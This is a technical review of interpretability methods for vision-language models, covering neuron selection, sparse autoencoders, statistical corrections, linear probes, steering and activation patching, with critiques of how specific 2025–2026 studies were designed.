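Zhao and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular cultures, using CVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about photographs from many countries. Each question has a country and language label, and they sorted these labels into 25 groups. They used English translations throughout to avoid mistaking language differences for cultural ones.

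They recorded neurons on 5,178 questions, keeping only those that the model answered correctly, and selected the top 1% for each culture. They then switched these neurons off and tested the model on 5,196 other questions, some about the same culture and some about others. For Qwen2.5-VL, the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Score used to select neurons | Same culture | Other cultures |
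|---|---|---|
| Firing probability | +0.96 | +1.07 |
| Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 |
| Difference from average | −4.64 | −1.31 |
| Margin | −5.52 | −0.64 |

Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by only 0.19 points, possibly because many of them are rarely active. The comparison with other cultures is the stronger test because it uses the same score to select both sets of neurons.

The margin score gave a similar result in Pangea, a multilingual VLM (−4.33 points for the same culture and −0.72 for others). The effect was much weaker in LLaVA-1.6 (−1.39 and −0.63). In that model, low-entropy neurons caused the largest drop, but it affected all cultures equally.

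These results are good evidence that some neurons matter more for one group of questions than for the rest, but it is less clear that culture is the reason. One group may have more questions about food and another more about buildings, and the photographs may differ in landscape or quality. Translation also leaves local names in place. For example, one question from India is about the occasion on which people eat the sweet in the picture, and the four options are all Indian festivals. A neuron that responds to the names of those festivals would seem culture-sensitive even if the picture did not affect it. Matching topics across cultures and repeating the analysis without images would test these explanations.

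Keeping only correct answers can also leave a small sample that includes lucky guesses. Pangea correctly answered 21.8% of the 101 Japanese questions used for selection, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Its "Japanese" neurons were therefore selected using 22 questions, many of which it probably answered correctly by luck. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues noted that the results for this culture looked unusual and attributed this to the small number of correct answers.

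### The same pictures with different tasks

Researchers can rule out differences between pictures by using the same ones for every class. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, used the same 12,000 photographs for four tasks: VQA, reading text in the image, captioning, and matching images with text. They recorded neurons only at the final token.

They also scored neurons differently. First they found the attention heads that mattered most for each task. Then they calculated how strongly each neuron's output pushed the model towards the correct answer, and how much weaker this push became when they disrupted those heads. The table shows how much VQA accuracy fell, relative to its original level, when they switched off the top 1% of neurons under each score:

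| Score | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer, via attention heads | 27.3% | 36.5% |
| Firing probability | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Mean activation | 6.8% | 22.1% |
| Entropy | 3.2% | −2.4% (accuracy rose) |
| Random neurons | 0.9% | 2.5% |

A neuron can thus be very active during a task, or active mostly during that task, but have little effect on the answer. But the new score had an advantage in this test because it already used the correct answers and the effects of disrupting the model.

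The tasks used the same pictures but differed in the wording of the instruction and the form of the answer. VQA needs a word or two, while captioning needs a sentence. Some "VQA neurons" may therefore be neurons that promote short, common answers. Wang, Hu and Jiang found that neurons specific to VQA mainly strengthened broad guesses about the answer, whereas neurons shared with image-text matching strengthened words for details in the picture.

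A property common among the photographs can also affect the result. The photographs came partly from a dataset made for text reading, so they tended to contain writing. At first, the neurons that mattered most for captioning included many that the model also used for reading text. When Wang, Hu and Jiang removed the writing from the photographs, the neurons shared by captioning and VQA became the most important group.

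### Groups of neurons as fuzzy sets

A concept may depend on many neurons, each of which may contribute to many concepts. Wang, Zhao and colleagues represented this with fuzzy sets, in which membership ranges from 0 to 1. They studied 80 kinds of object in two models, LLaVA-NeXT and Janus-Pro.

For each concept, such as "dog", they generated pictures with Stable Diffusion and used its attention maps to find the patches that showed the dog. They replaced those patches with random noise inside the image encoder. The VLM then captioned both versions, and they compared each neuron's average activation over the words of the two captions. For every picture, they listed the 100 neurons whose activation fell most when the dog disappeared. A neuron's degree of membership is

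μ = normalised (c × s),

where c is the share of pictures for which the neuron made the list, and s is the square root of its average fall in activation on those pictures. A neuron listed for 150 of 200 pictures has c = 0.75. After they kept the top fifth by membership, a concept had 601 neurons on average in LLaVA-NeXT, or 0.17% of the total.

This design controls for the scene well, since both versions of the picture are identical outside the masked patches. But the captions also differ. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT's caption changed from "a dog swimming in the water" to "water with ripples". A neuron that helps to produce the word "dog" would be listed even if it responded only to the text generated so far. Giving the model the same fixed caption with both versions would remove this difference. Random noise is also an unusual input, and it may have effects beyond removing the object. One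 could measure these effects by adding the same amount of noise to patches elsewhere in the picture.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to question words such as "what" and "how many" by comparing 500 questions of each type with statements in which the answer replaced the question word. "How many dogs are outside?" would become something like "Five dogs are outside". The picture stays the same, but the statement adds the answer and may also change the punctuation and word order. A neuron on the "how many" list could respond to any of these differences.

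Setting LLaVA-NeXT's neurons for the relevant objects and question words to zero lowered performance on one VQA dataset by around 10%, although these were fewer than 1% of the model's neurons. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero made almost no difference. Amplifying the selected neurons raised accuracy on VQA v2 only slightly, from 58.85% to 59.06%.

### Sparse autoencoder features

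Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, such as mobile phones and rulers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these. It rewrites an activation vector v as a combination of a few items from a large learned set, called features:

f = σ(W₁(v − b)), v̂ = W₂f + b.

Here f holds the feature activations, σ is a nonlinear function and v̂ is the reconstruction of v. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector b. In the basic version, it minimises ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the second term penalises large or numerous feature activations.

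Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained such networks on the activations of image encoders, including CLIP. To measure whether a feature responds to a single concept, they proposed a monosemanticity score. They rescale the feature's activation on each image n to a value aₙ between 0 and 1. A separate image model, DINOv2, supplies the similarity sₙₘ of every pair of images. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how active the feature is for both:

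MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ, summed over all pairs of different images.

The best original neuron in CLIP's last layer scored 0.01. The best feature scored 0.82 when the autoencoder had as many features as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. In a user study with 1,000 comparisons, people chose which of two sets of images had the clearer focus, and they picked the higher-scoring set 82.8% of the time.

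Part of the gap between neurons and features comes from the formula. For example, in a set of four pictures, two parrots might have similarity 0.9, while a ruler and a phone have similarity 0.1 to everything else. A feature with activation 1 for both parrots and 0 for the others scores 0.9. If its activation for the ruler rises to 0.5, the score drops to 0.5, even though the parrots still have the highest activations. Ordinary neurons have moderate activations for many images, so their scores fall close to the average similarity across the collection. A feature active for only two near-identical photographs scores almost 1.

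A high score also does not show which shared property of the images the feature responds to. One of the highest-scoring features was active for close-ups of koalas. Such photographs may share grey fur, a face in the centre and eucalyptus leaves, and the score would be the same whichever of these activated the feature. Testing it on images of koalas in other places, and of other animals among eucalyptus leaves, would help distinguish these possibilities.

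Pach and colleagues did not vary a question when they measured these features, and CLIP's image encoder does not take a question as input. They also changed features inside LLaVA, which altered its answers. When they raised a feature's activation, the output included the feature's concept and still followed the prompt in 42.4% of cases. But a feature for golden retrievers could trigger mentions of any dog, and some features had no clear effect.

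*NeuronEye* (2026) uses the question to select clusters of sparse features, then maps where in the image those clusters are active. For "Is the small elephant touching the big elephant?", the map highlights a few parts of the picture. If the map changes when the question changes, this selection step may be the cause, even if the features themselves describe only the image.

### How many neurons pass by chance

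Suppose a researcher tests whether each of LLaVA-1.5's 352,256 neurons distinguishes counting questions from colour questions, and accepts those with a p-value below 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time. Even if none of the neurons distinguishes the two, about 3,500 will pass. Ranking the neurons and keeping the top 1% has the same problem, though less obviously, because it always selects about 3,500 neurons, whether or not any are selective.

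*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces this effect in a language model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several measurements of the model's internals correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive.

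The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive among 352,256 neurons at or below 5%, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 352,256, or about 0.00000014. This threshold excludes many neurons that really are selective.

Researchers who can accept a few mistakes control the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of false positives among the accepted neurons. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With m neurons and a tolerated share q, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

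p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m.

They then accept the first k neurons. For example, if q is 0.05 and the rule stops at k = 1,000, the threshold is 1,000 × 0.05 / 352,256, or about 0.00014. If no neuron were selective, about 50 would have p-values below this threshold by chance, or 5% of the 1,000 accepted. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

The p-values will be wrong if the test treats the 150 image tokens from each of 100 pictures as 15,000 independent observations, because tokens from the same picture resemble each other. Using one pooled value per picture avoids this error. If several questions share a picture, the test must also account for that.

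Neither correction removes a confound such as scene type. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. The copy has learned nothing about counting, but its activations still differ between bright and dark pictures or long and short questions. If the analysis finds as many "counting neurons" in the copy as in the trained model, such simple differences are a likely explanation for them.

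### Selecting and testing on separate data

A neuron's measured selectivity is its true selectivity plus noise. Picking the neurons with the highest scores favours those whose noise happened to be positive, so their average score on the same data overstates their true selectivity. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". In its example, researchers find no overall change in the firing of a group of brain cells, then split the cells by their initial activity. Firing then seems to increase in the cells that started low and decrease in those that started high, which noise alone can produce. *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience* also warns against choosing the most predictive variables and testing their significance on the same scans.

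The effect can be large with so many neurons. If each of the 352,256 neurons in LLaVA-1.5 predicted the answers to 3,000 yes/no questions at random, with equal numbers of each correct answer, the most accurate neuron would still be right about 54% of the time.

Musacchio, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Taking Shortcuts for Categorical VQA Using Super Neurons*, measured how such scores change on new data. They treated each activation as a classifier that answers "yes" when its value exceeds a threshold near zero, and selected those that were more accurate than the model's own answers. On 3,000 balanced questions from CLEVR, the best activation in LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.4%, against 52.3% for the model. On separate questions, the selected activations together scored 51.5% and the model 51.3%, so the advantage almost disappeared. In a small Qwen3-VL model, the advantage remained. The best activation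 scored 88.6% on the first set, against 84.7% for the model, and the selected activations together scored 88.3% on the second, against 83.7%.

On questions about which object hides another, the selected activations of the same Qwen3-VL model appeared to outperform the model itself by 11.8 points on the first set, but the model outperformed them by 7.1 points on the second. Selection by luck may not be the only cause, because Musacchio and colleagues balanced the answers in the first set, and the second set may have had a different mix.

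The two sets should have no images in common. VQA datasets often have several questions about one image, and if a researcher splits the questions at random, a neuron that responds to something peculiar to that image can pass both stages. Wang, Hu and Jiang avoided this by splitting their data by image: 7,000 for finding neurons, 2,000 for tuning a later step and 3,000 for testing.

Selecting neurons on one set of questions and testing them on another protects only against chance results, because a confound in the dataset will be present in both sets. Zhao and colleagues split their questions this way, but both halves came from CVQA. If Indian questions in one half list Indian festivals as options, those in the other half probably do too, and a neuron that responds to the festival names will pass the test. Finding out whether it responds to anything else requires questions in which the names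 and the pictures vary independently.

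## Reading properties of the input from activations

A property of the input can affect many neurons so slightly that none of them seems to respond to it. Suppose a brown object shifts each of 1,000 neurons by a tenth of a standard deviation, with independent noise. A researcher could then distinguish brown objects from others with only 52% accuracy using one neuron, but with 94% accuracy using the sum of all 1,000. A linear probe can find such sums. It reads a property from a whole activation vector, usually the residual stream, so the researcher needn't know in advance which neurons matter.

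### Training a linear probe

The researcher first labels the inputs. For questions about an object's colour, the label might be one of eight colours. The next step is to choose a layer and a token position, such as the final token after layer 20, and record the activation vector h there for every input. The VLM itself stays unchanged throughout. The probe gives each colour c a score,

s(c) = w(c) · h + b(c),

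and predicts the colour with the highest score. In the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, h has 4,096 numbers, so this probe has 8 × 4,097 = 32,776 weights to learn. The most common method, logistic regression, turns the scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights to make the correct training labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

Accuracy counts only on inputs left out of training, because with 800 training inputs and 4,096 numbers for each, some set of weights will nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are meaningless. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) used the typical procedure of training on four-fifths of the inputs and testing on the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was left out.

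The probe is deliberately simple. The pixels already determine every visible property of a picture, so a large enough network could read any such property from the first layer, which would reveal little about the VLM. A linear probe succeeds only where a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), probes for several visual cues scored only 13–32% before the image encoder's first layer, and accuracy peaked in the encoder's late layers or the language model's early ones.

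### Keeping each image on one side of the split

As with neurons, splitting the questions at random can inflate a probe's test score. If each image has five questions and 80% of all questions go into the training set, 99.8% of the test questions share an image with at least one training question. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) points out that in models with a causal mask and the image first, the image-token activations are identical for all five questions. The test vector is then an exact copy of a training vector, so a probe for "the scene contains a brown cube" could score almost 100% by memorising which vectors had that label. At the final token, the five vectors differ but are still similar.

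The remedy is to put each image and everything made from it in either training or testing, not both. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) keeps the original and altered versions of each image together. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, keeps together all inputs from the same video, as well as matched sets of two or four inputs.

### The logit lens

The logit lens reads words from activations without any training. At its last layer, a language model normalises the final token's vector and multiplies it by an output matrix U, which gives every vocabulary entry a score. The logit lens, as *iLens* (2026) defines it, applies the same two steps to a vector from any layer ℓ and position p:

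scores = U · norm(h(ℓ, p)).

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the logit lens to image tokens, where a patch showing a cat may give "cat" a high score. The lens needs no training, so it cannot learn patterns from the researcher's dataset, although the VLM may have learned similar patterns in its own training.

The lens can miss information that is present. It works best on vectors that resemble those of the last layer. It does much worse on image tokens as they enter the language model (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026, *Decoder-as-a-Probe*). Its output can also be uninformative at late layers. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the top words for image patches were often commas, "a" or "in". After the researchers removed a component that the vectors shared with text in general, words such as "bench" and "refrigerator"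 appeared instead.

Comparing only the relevant words avoids part of this problem. To check whether the image tokens covering a traffic light contain its colour, Veikherman and colleagues calculate the share of other colour words that rank below "red". Irrelevant tokens such as commas don't affect this score, even if they rank above every colour word. A logistic regression then combines the scores from every layer, with one weight per layer instead of thousands.

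De Senneville and colleagues approximated the whole language model by a linear function of the image tokens, for a fixed question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" With 16 examples, this readout chose correctly among four colours 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for a trained probe. The trained probe was better at naming objects, with 86.8% against 78.7%.

### What each control can detect

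Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish brown objects from red ones, which are equally common. In the pictures, 90% of the brown objects are cubes and 90% of the red ones are spheres. A probe that reads only shape will do well on new pictures of the same kind:

| Test | Probe that reads colour | Probe that reads shape |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures with the same mix | 100% | 90% |
| Shuffled labels | 50% | 50% |
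| Question without the picture | 50% | 50% |
| Brown spheres and red cubes only | 100% | 0% |

For the shuffled-label control, the researcher reassigns the labels at random and trains a new probe. The label "brown" is now unrelated to both the colour and the shape, so the new probe scores 50% whether the original probe used the colour or the shape. The control therefore cannot detect a confound.

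In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes distinguished runs with the real image from runs without it with at least 99% accuracy. With random labels, accuracy did not exceed 53% at any layer of any model, which rules out the possibility that a probe can separate any two groups of inputs. But probes also distinguished real images from random noise with at least 99% accuracy, so the high scores may not reflect anything specific in the pictures.

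Shuffled labels can show whether a probe succeeds by memorising images, but only if all questions about an image get the same random label. If every question gets its own random label, the training labels carry no information about the test labels, so the probe scores about 50% on the test set however much it has memorised. With one label per image, a probe that memorises images will score far above 50% if questions about the same image appear in both the training and test sets.

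Question-only readouts test whether the label can be predicted from the text alone. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, used them to study four visual judgments: the colour of an outlined object, which side of a picture has more dots, where one object lies relative to another, and the full shape of a partly hidden object. Four models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families averaged 87.2–91.4% on these tasks, compared with 31.3% for guessing. For each task, the researchers averaged the image-token vectors at each layer and trained a linear readout on 800 images. The readout predicted the correct labels for the other 200 images well above chance at several layers.

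They then trained readouts on the question tokens with no image. These stayed near chance on the first three tasks but did better on hidden shapes. There were six possible shapes, and each question listed four of them as options, so ruling out the other two would raise the accuracy of a guess from 17% to 25%. The readouts trained with images still did better at most layers, so the listed options cannot fully explain their accuracy.

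A visual confound requires a different baseline. *CueClash* (2026) studies how VLMs judge depth, which can often be predicted from two-dimensional features of the picture. It compares a probe for depth with a predictor that receives only two-dimensional measurements. If the probe does no better than this predictor, it may be reading the same features. Even a better result is ambiguous, because the activations may hold those features in a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

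Held-out combinations provide a stronger test. The researcher trains the probe on brown cubes and red spheres, then tests it on brown spheres and red cubes, as in the last row of the table. *Have I Seen Enough?* similarly holds out whole families of footage, and also excludes the test family when choosing the layer. If the probe scores low on new combinations, it may rely on shape rather than color, or the VLM may represent brown differently in cubes and spheres. Training on all four combinations in equal numbers would help to distinguish these explanations.

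### Probing diagrams

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of diagrams whose properties they could control. Each diagram had five lettered nodes, some connected by arrows. They varied 11 properties, including the colour of node A, the direction of the arrow between A and B, and the number of arrows. They placed the nodes at random in the training diagrams and in fixed layouts in the test diagrams.

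The researchers' first probes scored 100% on some image patches, but a probe for the colour of node A could do this without identifying the node. It only had to detect the colour of the patch it was reading, which was correct wherever the test layout had node A. The researchers therefore added training diagrams without node A, labelled "not applicable", so that the probe had to distinguish node A from the other nodes. When they later moved node A to the left of the diagram, the area of high accuracy moved with it.

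In Qwen3-VL, probes could read a node's properties from patches near the node, but counts from almost any patch, including the blank background. Among the question tokens, accuracy for most properties rose sharply at the words that named the node or arrow, which are the first positions where the model can identify the object the question is about.

The researchers also tested whether the answers depended on these vectors. They replaced the vectors at every position where the probe beat chance with an average vector, and compared the result with replacing the same number at random positions. The last column of this table gives the difference, in percentage points, for replacements at the language model's input:

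| Property | Guessing | Qwen3-VL's answers | Extra change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of node A | 20.0% | 78.4% | −52.0 |
| Colour of the arrow | 12.5% | 80.6% | −28.8 |
| Whether an arrow exists | 50.0% | 81.2% | −2.5 |
| Direction of the arrow | 50.0% | 53.9% | −0.5 |
| Whether a two-step path exists | 50.0% | 55.9% | −0.3 |

For direction and paths, the answers were already near chance, so the replacement had almost no accuracy to remove.

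Yoshida and colleagues conclude that signals about direction and paths are present even though the model answers badly. Their evidence is weaker here than for the other properties. They counted any accuracy above chance as a success and took the best patch at each layer. With 200 test diagrams, independent random guesses of the direction at 200 patches would score about 60% at the best patch. In their appendix, they describe these properties as "poorly captured by linear probes". Repeating the search for the best patch with shuffled labels would give a fairer threshold than 50%.

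### Comparing probes with the model's answers

A probe may succeed where the model fails, but the two are not doing quite the same task. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared probes at three stages of several older VLMs with the answers those models gave. At each stage they averaged the vectors over all positions. The results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 were:

| Task | Image encoder | Projector | Language model output | Model's answer | Guessing |
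|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 6.6% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting up to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25.0% |
| Relative position | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25.0% |

The dog-breed result suggests that the language model receives the relevant detail but does not use it, although part of the gap between the probes and the model comes from training. The model had to name the breeds without the training on labelled photographs that the probes received. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA were about dog breeds.

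Relative position has the opposite pattern: the language model answered 63% of questions correctly, while the encoder probe reached only about 50%. The probe's accuracy understates what the encoder's output contains, because the language model gets all its visual information from that output. Guessing from the question does not explain the difference, since a text-only model scored 25.6%. A larger version of LLaVA-1.5 reached 74.0%, while the encoder probe stayed at 50.5%. The probe more likely missed the spatial information, because averaging over patches obscures which object was where, although Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder for losing it.

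They also ran a shuffled-label control on another model, LLaVA-NeXT. Most scores were near chance, but counting from the language model's output scored 9.0%. Guessing among four equally common numbers should score about 25%, so the low score suggests a problem with the test.

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a VLM has the information it needs when it gives a wrong answer. They asked about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, and used their version of the logit lens to look for both the object and the correct attribute in the image tokens. By their estimate, the information was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

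Because their readout makes mistakes, they also calculated a lower bound. Let n be the share of errors in which it finds no evidence, and n₋ the same share after a change that makes the relevant object harder to see, such as blurring. The bound is

1 − n / n₋.

A readout that often detects evidence in degraded images has a small n₋, which lowers the bound. The results were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, assuming the readout behaves on degraded images much as it does when the information is missing. The researchers then increased the model's attention to the object in question. This corrected errors twice as often where the readout had detected evidence as where it had not, which suggests that the readout detects something the model can use.

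Probe accuracy also depends on the position of the activations. Zhang, Fang and Liang trained VLMs to produce extra internal vectors, meant to represent the relevant part of the image, before answering. In their baseline model, a probe predicted the correct option 69.1% of the time from the state that produces the answer, but only 32.5% from the last extra vector. The first result is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from that state. Corrupting the extra vectors changed answer accuracy by at most about four points in each of the five models they trained, so these vectors contributed little to the answer.

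A property can also remain readable after it has stopped mattering at that position. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang copied image-token vectors between matched pictures with different answers. In early and middle layers, this moved the model's scores towards the other picture's answer more often than a control did. In the last layers tested, the effect was no longer consistent, although some labels were still readable there. By then, the model had probably passed the information to later tokens.

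### The CARD study

A model may also use a property for one question and ignore it for another. *CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) tests this with a cooperative game on a grid. Two agents each hold a lever that keeps a gate open, and a traveller has to pass through both gates. Each agent can see up to five squares away and should let go only after it has seen the traveller cross. The VLM receives four to eight frames of the game and answers questions about what one agent saw (belief), whether that agent could know what happened (knowledge) and what that agent should do (action).

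The study used four kinds of scenario, because the crossing could happen or not, and could be within the agent's view or outside it. Together they expose models that reach the right answer in the wrong way. For the question of whether to release the lever, three strategies would have these results:

| Strategy | Crossing, in view | Crossing, out of view | No crossing, in view | No crossing, out of view |
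|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow what the agent saw | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Release after any crossing | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Never release | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

All four models (Qwen2-VL, Gemma 4, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2.5) always answered "never release" for both lever-holders. That is correct in three of the four kinds of scenario, so an overall accuracy score would have hidden the problem. On the belief question, the models mostly answered that the agent had seen the crossing whenever there was one, even if it was out of view.

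To find a "belief" direction, the researchers showed the VLM each clip with a correct statement about what the agent saw, and then with its negation. They trained linear probes on the outputs of single attention heads at the final token to distinguish the correct statements from their negations. Accuracy on new scenarios was 78–94%, depending on the model, and close to 50% with shuffled labels.

Shuffling could not rule out a confound, so the researchers also changed the inputs. Some statements had an extra clause saying the agent could not see, and some clips had shown the agent's limited view instead of the whole grid. When the researchers used the whole grid and the original wording for both statements, accuracy changed by no more than two points. When they added the clause without any real difference in view, probe accuracy stayed near chance. So neither the clause nor the change of view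 explains the result.

The probe may instead detect whether text and picture match in general, since the two statements still differ in whether they fit the clip. In the shuffled-label experiment, Qwen2-VL's probes with correct labels scored 98.1% for statements about belief, 98.0% for action and 98.0% for knowledge, as a general "true statement" signal would produce. Testing the belief probe on true and false statements about something unrelated, such as the colour of a gate, would help show whether it detects belief or a general match.

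The researchers then changed the activations along the probe's direction, a technique called steering. For the 56 most accurate attention heads, they replaced each head's output z with

z + 10σu or z − 10σu,

where u is the probe's direction and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it. For one of the lever-holders, they counted how many of 144 scenarios received different answers under the two changes:

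| Model | Belief answers, steering belief | Action answers, steering belief | Action answers, steering action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.3% | 4.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 31.9% | 5.6% | 0% |

Steering belief also changed 29–40% of the knowledge answers. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models represent the agent's belief but do not use it to choose an action. Removing the belief direction also left the action answers almost unchanged, as did steering at other token positions in Qwen2-VL. A model with 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

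### What a failed steering test can show

The last column of the table weakens that conclusion. Even steering along the direction for action changed none of the action answers, so the experiment has no positive control for those answers. Steering might be unable to change them even along a direction that the model does use.

One likely reason is that the answers were constant to begin with. If a model strongly prefers "don't release", steering could raise the score of "release" considerably without changing the answer. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the answers were not fixed, but the variation came mainly from questions about the traveller. Comparing the scores of the two possible answers would show changes that counting different answers misses.

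To check the method, they steered the models on CLEVR questions, where accuracy rose by up to 60 points. This shows that the intervention can affect answers, but not that the effect is specific to the property. Gemma 4's counting accuracy rose by 60 points when they steered along the direction for shape, but by only 26 points along the direction for counting. Gains this large may come from a change in something more general, such as the form of the answer. The changes in belief answers could have a similar cause.

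The direction may also be wrong, because a probe learns whichever direction best separates the labels in its training data, and later layers of the VLM may use a different one for the same property. De Senneville and colleagues cite earlier evidence that directions based on the average vector for each class steer better than a probe's weights. But in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), steering along probe weights changed the targeted object or feature in a model's description of a scene and left the rest accurate.

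A more convincing version of the CARD test would use scenarios in which the model sometimes answers "release" and sometimes "don't release". The researchers would first find a direction that reliably changes this answer, then steer belief by a comparable amount. If this changed the belief answers but not the scores, it would be much harder to attribute the unchanged scores to the method.

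## Replacing activations to see what the answer depends on

Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the same model computed for a different input. Unlike steering, it does not require the researcher to estimate a direction. The researcher usually copies the whole vector but can also copy only the part that lies along one direction.

### Activation patching step by step

Take a counterfactual pair with the question "What shape is the brown object?" Picture A shows a brown cube, and picture B shows a brown sphere in the same place. The procedure has four steps:

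1. Run the model on A (the donor) and save its activations.
2. Run the model on B (the receiver) and record its scores for "cube" and "sphere".
3. Run the model on B again, but at one layer and a chosen set of positions, overwrite the states with those saved from A. The later layers then work from this mixture.
4. Compare the new scores with those from the two unpatched runs.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a word before it converts all the scores to probabilities. Here the logit difference is

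D = logit("cube") − logit("sphere").

The restoration score expresses the effect of the patch as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

R = (D_patched − D_B) / (D_A − D_B).

Suppose D is 4 for picture A and −3 for picture B, and patching the image tokens at layer 10 raises D for picture B to 2.6. Then R = (2.6 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8. An R of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an R of 1 means the output favors "cube" as strongly as it did for picture A.

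Some studies calculate R from probabilities instead, which can give a different result. If "cube" and "sphere" are the only plausible answers, a patch that raises D from −3 to 1 scores 0.57 with logits but 0.73 with probabilities. Using probabilities can also hide a real effect when the model is very confident in its answers. If D is 10 for A and −10 for B, a patch that raises it from −10 to −4 scores 0.3 with logits but only 0.02 with probabilities.

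The score also depends on how the answer is measured and whether R is clipped. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) scored the complete answer because their answers were numbers, which can take several tokens. They kept values of R below 0 and above 1. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used the probability of the donor's answer and clipped R to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping sets negative scores to zero, which hides cases where a patch pushes the answer the wrong way. It also gives a positive average to a patch that has no real effect but whose scores scatter around zero.

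The donor's answer should also vary. If it is always "left", an attention head that simply favours "left" may look like one that carries the object's position. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) avoids this by choosing donors so that each answer occurs equally often.

Some scores are known in advance and can be used to check the code. Patching every image token before the first layer amounts to swapping the pictures, so R should be 1. (In Qwen3-VL, the researcher must also replace the visual features that the model adds in the next few layers.) Patching image tokens after the last layer should have no effect, because no later layer uses them. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar check, in which replacing the output of a whole block of the image encoder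 reproduced the donor's result exactly in every run. Patching between the first and last layers is more informative, because it shows at which layers the score falls for the image tokens and at which positions it rises instead.

A patch copies everything that differs between the two runs at the chosen positions, and a token's location only roughly indicates what information it contains. Niu, Zhu and Che changed the height of one bar in a chart by one tick and patched image tokens where they enter the language model. Tokens around the changed top of the bar had an average R of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.94 in InternVL3.5. Tokens covering the part of the bar that was the same in both charts averaged 0.33 and 0.49. Some tokens at the border probably belonged to both sets. The image encoder had also mixed information between image patches before this point, so a token over an unchanged part of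 the bar could reflect the bar's height.

### Attention knockout

Attention knockout blocks a route between positions instead of replacing the states there. Before the softmax turns attention scores into weights, the researcher adds −∞ to the scores for the chosen pairs of positions. Their weights become zero, and the remaining weights grow to add up to one. For example, suppose the final token's attention weights are 0.5 for the image, 0.3 for the question and 0.2 for other tokens. Blocking the image removes visual information, but it also doubles the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

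Blocking attention in a single layer often has little effect, because the same information can pass in the next one. Researchers therefore block several consecutive layers at once and move this window through the model. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked all tokens after the image from attending to the tokens that showed the object. In LLaVA models, this lowered performance considerably in the early to middle layers but hardly at all in later layers. Because all the later tokens were blocked together, the experiment shows in which layers the model takes information from the object's tokens, but not whether that information goes straight to the final token or through the question first.

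### What the second input removes

For patching, the second input determines what the result means. Here are some ways to make one for the picture of a brown cube:

| Second input | What changes besides the shape | Does it support a different answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the image tokens | Colour, scene, layout and the normal range of activations | No |
| Blank image | Colour, scene and layout | No |
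| Photograph of another object | Background, lighting, size and position | Yes |
| Local edit of the same picture | Traces of the editing, sometimes nearby pixels | Yes |

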